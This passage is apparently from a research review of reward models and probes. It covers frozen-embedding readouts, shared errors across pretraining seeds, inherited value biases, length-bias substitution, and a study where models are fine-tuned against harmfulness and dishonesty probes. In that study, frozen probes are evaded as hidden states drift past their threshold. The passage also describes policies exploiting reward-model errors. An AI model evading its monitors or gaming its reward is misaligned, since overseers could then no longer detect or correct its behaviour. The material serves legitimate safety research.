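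The training target also matters. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log-probability ratio but changes what it is trained to predict. Ordinary implicit training constrains only the total over a finished solution, so many ways of dividing the reward among the tokens fit the data equally well. The paper instead averages the ratio over the tokens written so far and trains that average, at every point in a solution, to predict whether the final answer will be correct.

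In ProcessBench, a model has to locate errors in mathematical solutions whose format differs from the training data. On Qwen3-0.6B, the new method had an F1 score of 39.1, compared with 25.4 for an earlier implicit model trained on the same kind of labels and 38.2 for an explicit model. The new method also normalises for length and adds a margin between correct and incorrect solutions, so training at every point may not account for the whole gain. But an implicit reward can evidently still work when the format changes, if training constrains the scores that the monitor will later use.

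## Reward models: frozen embeddings, base models and length bias

Razin and colleagues trained the whole backbone along with each readout. A developer can instead freeze the backbone, compute one vector per response (its embedding), and train only a small explicit readout on those vectors. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with fine-tuning.

The study trained two kinds of readout on 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma-2B: a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, and LightGBM, a decision-tree method. It compared them with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-2B. With 10,000 training examples, training and evaluation took 8 seconds for LightGBM and 28 seconds for the network on a CPU, while the fine-tuned Gemma-2B took 79 minutes on a GPU.

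The prompts came from Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless dialogue. Sun and colleagues used an existing reward model in place of human labellers, which let them vary the share of wrong labels from about 5 to 45%. They report the same pattern for both small readouts.

| Condition | Against fine-tuned GPT-2 | Against fine-tuned Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | better | about equal |
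| Helpful dialogue | better | worse |
| Many wrong labels | better | equal or better |
| Few labels | better | equal or better |

The comparison with GPT-2 favours features over capacity, since a tiny readout on Gemma's frozen embeddings beat a model with hundreds of millions of trained parameters but weaker pretraining. The shortfall on helpful dialogue is harder to explain because fine-tuning Gemma changes both features and capacity. Fine-tuned Gemma improved more than the small readouts as labels became more plentiful and accurate. When many labels were wrong, it lost its advantage, probably because it could fit more of the errors. All the test prompts came from the same two collections as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't show which approach generalizes better to new kinds of dialogue.

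### A linear readout on an earlier layer

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, kept the readout linear and varied the layer it reads. Their reward models judge responses to questions about images. They averaged the response's hidden states at one layer of a frozen Qwen3-VL model, then trained the readout to score a real caption above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. They trained without human preferences but used a labelled benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose the layer.

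At all four model sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, the best layer was 4 to 12 layers below the last. On the 4-billion-parameter model, moving six layers down raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, which was not used to choose the layer, accuracy rose less, from 65.9% to 68.0%. Changing the loss, the number of training pairs, their order or the length of training shifted accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

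Li and colleagues also compared the linear readout with fine-tuning the language model, using 15,000 training pairs and the 2-billion-parameter backbone. The VL-RewardBench figures exclude items that also appear in the curated preference data.

| Training pairs | Part trained | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one detail altered | linear readout | 57.4% | 74.7% |
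| Curated preferences | linear readout | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| Curated preferences | whole language model | 61.3% | 72.7% |

On the curated preferences, fine-tuning beat the linear readout by 5.5 to 6.9 points. But a linear readout trained on altered captions did slightly better than the fine-tuned model on VL-RewardBench, so better training pairs could make up for a frozen backbone on that benchmark but not on the other. Across model sizes, full fine-tuning matched the linear readout on Multimodal RewardBench only at 8 billion parameters and above. It did worse on VL-RewardBench at 32 billion, though Li and colleagues had stopped that run early.

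The choice of pairs also changed what the readout learned, which can be hard to see from an overall score. Li and colleagues sorted the altered captions into quarters by how easily another vision model could detect the change, then trained one linear readout on each of two quarters. The two readouts were almost equally accurate on Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the first scored 72.0% at spotting hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning, while the second scored 78.4% and 56.8%. Both readouts had the same features and capacity, so the training pairs caused the difference.

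### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Developers often use a reward model to pick the best of several responses, but picking the highest score also favours responses that the model overrates. Suppose that response quality and the reward model's errors are independent, each follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is their sum. The highest of 16 rewards then averages 2.5, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. A second reward model would give the chosen response an average of 1.25 if its errors were independent of the first model's, about 1.9 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 2.5 if they were identical.

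An older experiment suggests that the backbone's pretraining strongly affects which errors reward models share. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task. They did this at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

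On familiar data, the 25 models had similar accuracy. In summarising Reddit posts, accuracy averaged 65.8% at the smallest size and 71.4% at the largest, with standard deviations below one point. But when one reward model chose the best of several responses, models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than models from the same run did, and this gap persisted in larger models. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time, both on the Reddit task and on helpful dialogue.

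The divergence did not show up in accuracy on familiar data. The architecture, labels and form of readout were the same throughout, so the divergence came from what the network had learned in pretraining.

Combining several reward models can cancel some of their errors. But only differences between rewards matter, so each model's scores can be shifted by a different amount, which makes a median or minimum across models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero.

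Ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run, and both beat individual models. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated errors that all its members made. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

Sun and colleagues found that averaging ten readouts on the same frozen embeddings also helped, with larger gains for LightGBM than for the network. The benefit shrank when few labels were wrong. This fits the pattern, since readouts that share an embedding can average out label noise but not recover information that the embedding lacks.

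### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models also differ systematically by model family. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success", and with communion, such as "friends".

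Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for a question about the worst thing, as expected if the models have opposite preferences. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3, respectively.

These public models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through. The source of the preference data made little difference to the gap, which remained with 13,000 to 77,000 pairs but largely disappeared at about 106,000.

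More training data doesn't always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training deliberately preserved the base models' ability to generate text.

The same difference appears in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues treated the change in log-probability from Gemma to Llama as an implicit reward, much like the one in DPO. The raw ratio is misleading for tokens that neither model would write, so they used

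½(p + q)(ln q − ln p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is 0.48. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion, the log-ratio is larger but the score is practically zero. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol.

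One-word answers are an unusual input for a reward model, and a preference for "Love" over "Freedom" is not clearly a mistake. The experiment still shows that preference data leaves some of a reward model's behaviour undetermined, and that this behaviour then depends on the pretrained backbone.

### Removing length and style shortcuts

A reward model may prefer long, confident or neatly formatted answers because raters often did. When it uses length as a shortcut, the backbone can affect whether it favours long or short answers. Li and colleagues trained linear readouts on the same altered captions with two backbones. On a category of Multimodal RewardBench where length largely predicts the correct answer, accuracy was 99.8% with the 2-billion-parameter backbone and 18.7% with the 8-billion one. The readout tended to favour short responses with the smaller backbone and long ones with the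 larger.

One remedy tries to separate the useful parts of the representation from the misleading ones. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) maps the backbone's embedding h to two shorter vectors, z_c for causal factors and z_n for the rest, and computes the reward from z_c alone with a linear readout. A decoder must rebuild h from both vectors together, so neither can be left empty. A second readout is trained to predict the preference from z_n, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A penalty also limits how much information z_c carries.

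Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy on mathematics and dialogue, including on unfamiliar datasets, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. But the training objective doesn't distinguish features that cause a preference from features that only correlate with it. If raters preferred longer answers in the training data, length predicts preference, so training pushes information about length out of z_n and towards z_c. The limit on z_c may remove weak shortcuts of this kind, but a strong one would predict preference well enough to be worth keeping. The method also retrains the backbone, so any improvement reflects changes to both the features and the network that uses them.

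Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, leave the representation and readout alone and change the weight of each training pair. They rewrite the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. They then measure how far the reward model's margin, the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, moves. If s is the average shift plus a penalty for any reversed preference, the pair's weight in training is

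max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the original margin is 1.5. If it falls to 0.9 when the formatting is neutralised, s is 0.6 and the pair gets a weight of 0.4. If it falls to −0.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.1. Liu and colleagues recalculate the weights throughout training because a pair that is harmless early on may support a shortcut later.

They tested the method on RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons are those in which style is a poor guide to quality.

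| Backbone | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | reweighted | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | ordinary | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | reweighted | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

Reweighting helped the smaller model about as much as doubling the size of the backbone. Guessing would give 50% on these pairwise comparisons, however, so the smaller model was no longer misled by style but still did no better than chance. Calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered hard accuracy to 38.5%, below ordinary training, because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were supposed to detect.

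### A small energy-based readout

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, provide some evidence that the readout matters. They freeze a trained reward model and add a network less than 3% of its size. The network takes the response's embedding e and a candidate reward r, and returns a score f(e, r) that is high when r fits e. At test time, r starts at the original reward and is adjusted step by step to maximise f. The final reward still depends only on the embedding, so the added network acts as a nonlinear readout on unchanged features.

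The training data are the original model's rewards with some noise added. Lochab and Zhang first discard about a quarter of the pairs, because the original model ranks them differently from the human labels. The table gives accuracy on a separate reward-model benchmark. In the best-of-several tests, the preferred response must beat more than one alternative.

| Test | Original | With added network |
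|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, pairs | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| Harmlessness, best of several | 36.8% | 39.4% |
| Helpfulness, pairs | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Helpfulness, best of several | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The added network raised the average from 42.7% to 46.0%, while three ways of combining an ensemble of reward models scored between 41.1% and 41.9%. With the added network, a language model trained on the rewards also took longer to begin exploiting them. A readout can evidently extract more useful information from a fixed embedding than the original linear layer did. The improvement may not come from greater capacity, because the new readout was also trained with a different objective and on cleaner data.

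### Why optimization makes the test harder

Users' prompts to a toxicity classifier or jailbreak detector may change over time, but ordinary users are not trying to maximise its score. A language model in reinforcement learning is. Training usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model overrates a certain kind of response by 1. With β = 0.5, that error makes such responses e², or about 7, times as likely relative to others. With β = 0.1, it makes them e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Responses that were too rare to appear in any test set can become typical.

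The shift therefore grows as training proceeds. Eisenstein and colleagues compared how pairs of reward models ranked a language model's responses at intervals during reinforcement learning. Agreement fell over time and was lowest when the penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

This problem may not show up on fixed benchmarks. Li and colleagues retrained their linear readout on a language model's own correct and incorrect outputs. When they used the new readout to choose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 points lower than with the model's default caption. The earlier readouts had not achieved this. Yet the new readout's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of two earlier readouts. Some of the training labels came from the same measure of absent objects, so the result does not show that the captions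 improved in other ways.

### When a length penalty changes something else

Optimization can also turn the removal of one shortcut into a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 8. Confidence is expressed in words in the model's output, and the AUC measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

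| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to a user's disagreement did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure moved from length to confidence, since hedging takes words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the rise in confidence is small, and shorter answers may have hurt accuracy more directly, for example by leaving less room to work out the answer.

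Testing the reward model alone can't reveal such an effect, because the effect also depends on the language model's answers. Suppose a language model writes long and short answers equally often, and a length penalty then makes short answers four times as likely as long ones. Short answers now make up 80% of the total. If 30% of both kinds are overconfident, the overall rate stays at 30%. But if 50% of short answers and 10% of long ones are overconfident, the rate rises from 30% to 42%. The reward model and its benchmark scores are the same in both cases, which differ only in how often the language model's short and long answers are overconfident.

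Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. No score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful bias correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every response is known. Measuring quality and several possible biases in the trained language model's own responses can distinguish them.

They also retested a published method that removes the statistical link between length and reward. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, which compete in training, four of the five models now penalised length. For three of these four, the new correlation was stronger than the original. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough to rule out a shift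 to another bias.

### Training against linear and nonlinear probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the effect of readout capacity by fine-tuning language models to lower the scores of probes on their own hidden states. This is a harsher test than ordinary reinforcement learning because training can change the features the probe reads, whereas a separate reward model's features stay fixed as the language model changes.

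One detector was a single linear probe, and another had a layer of ReLU units followed by 16 probes, any of which could flag a token. The researchers either froze the detector, updated it after every training step, or refitted it from scratch each time. They started from two models that readily answer harmful requests. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how harmful the answers to 40 new requests were. All the trained models kept at least 95% of their original general ability.

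| Detector during training | Mistral 7B, linear | Mistral 7B, nonlinear | Llama 3 8B, linear | Llama 3 8B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

Updating the detector lowered the harm score by 0.31 to 0.66 compared with freezing it. Switching from the linear probe to the larger readout had a smaller effect. The larger readout did worse when frozen, better when updated, and better on only one of the two models when refitted. Varying the number of nonlinear probes from 1 to 64 on Mistral also made little difference.

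Frozen probes failed because training moved the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers together across the probe's boundary. The two classes remained separable, but the old threshold no longer fell between them. Something similar happened when Shire and Kim replaced a probe's backbone. The frozen nonlinear detector also failed under training, despite its curved boundary. Updated probes followed the moving states, and some turned about 90 degrees from their original direction.

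In a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, updating the probes during training. On 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict its own beliefs, honesty rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with several linear probes. Using several probes seems to have helped more than making them nonlinear. The differences are uncertain because the researchers used the same 100 prompts to choose which stage of training to report.

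Lower harm scores did not always mean better answers, because a harmfulness probe measures only harm, not the overall quality of an answer. The models trained against these probes almost never refused outright. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were garbled.

New linear probes could still detect the target properties after models were trained against updated detectors. Their AUCs were 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before. Fine-tuning lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, so longer or stronger training might make these properties harder to detect.
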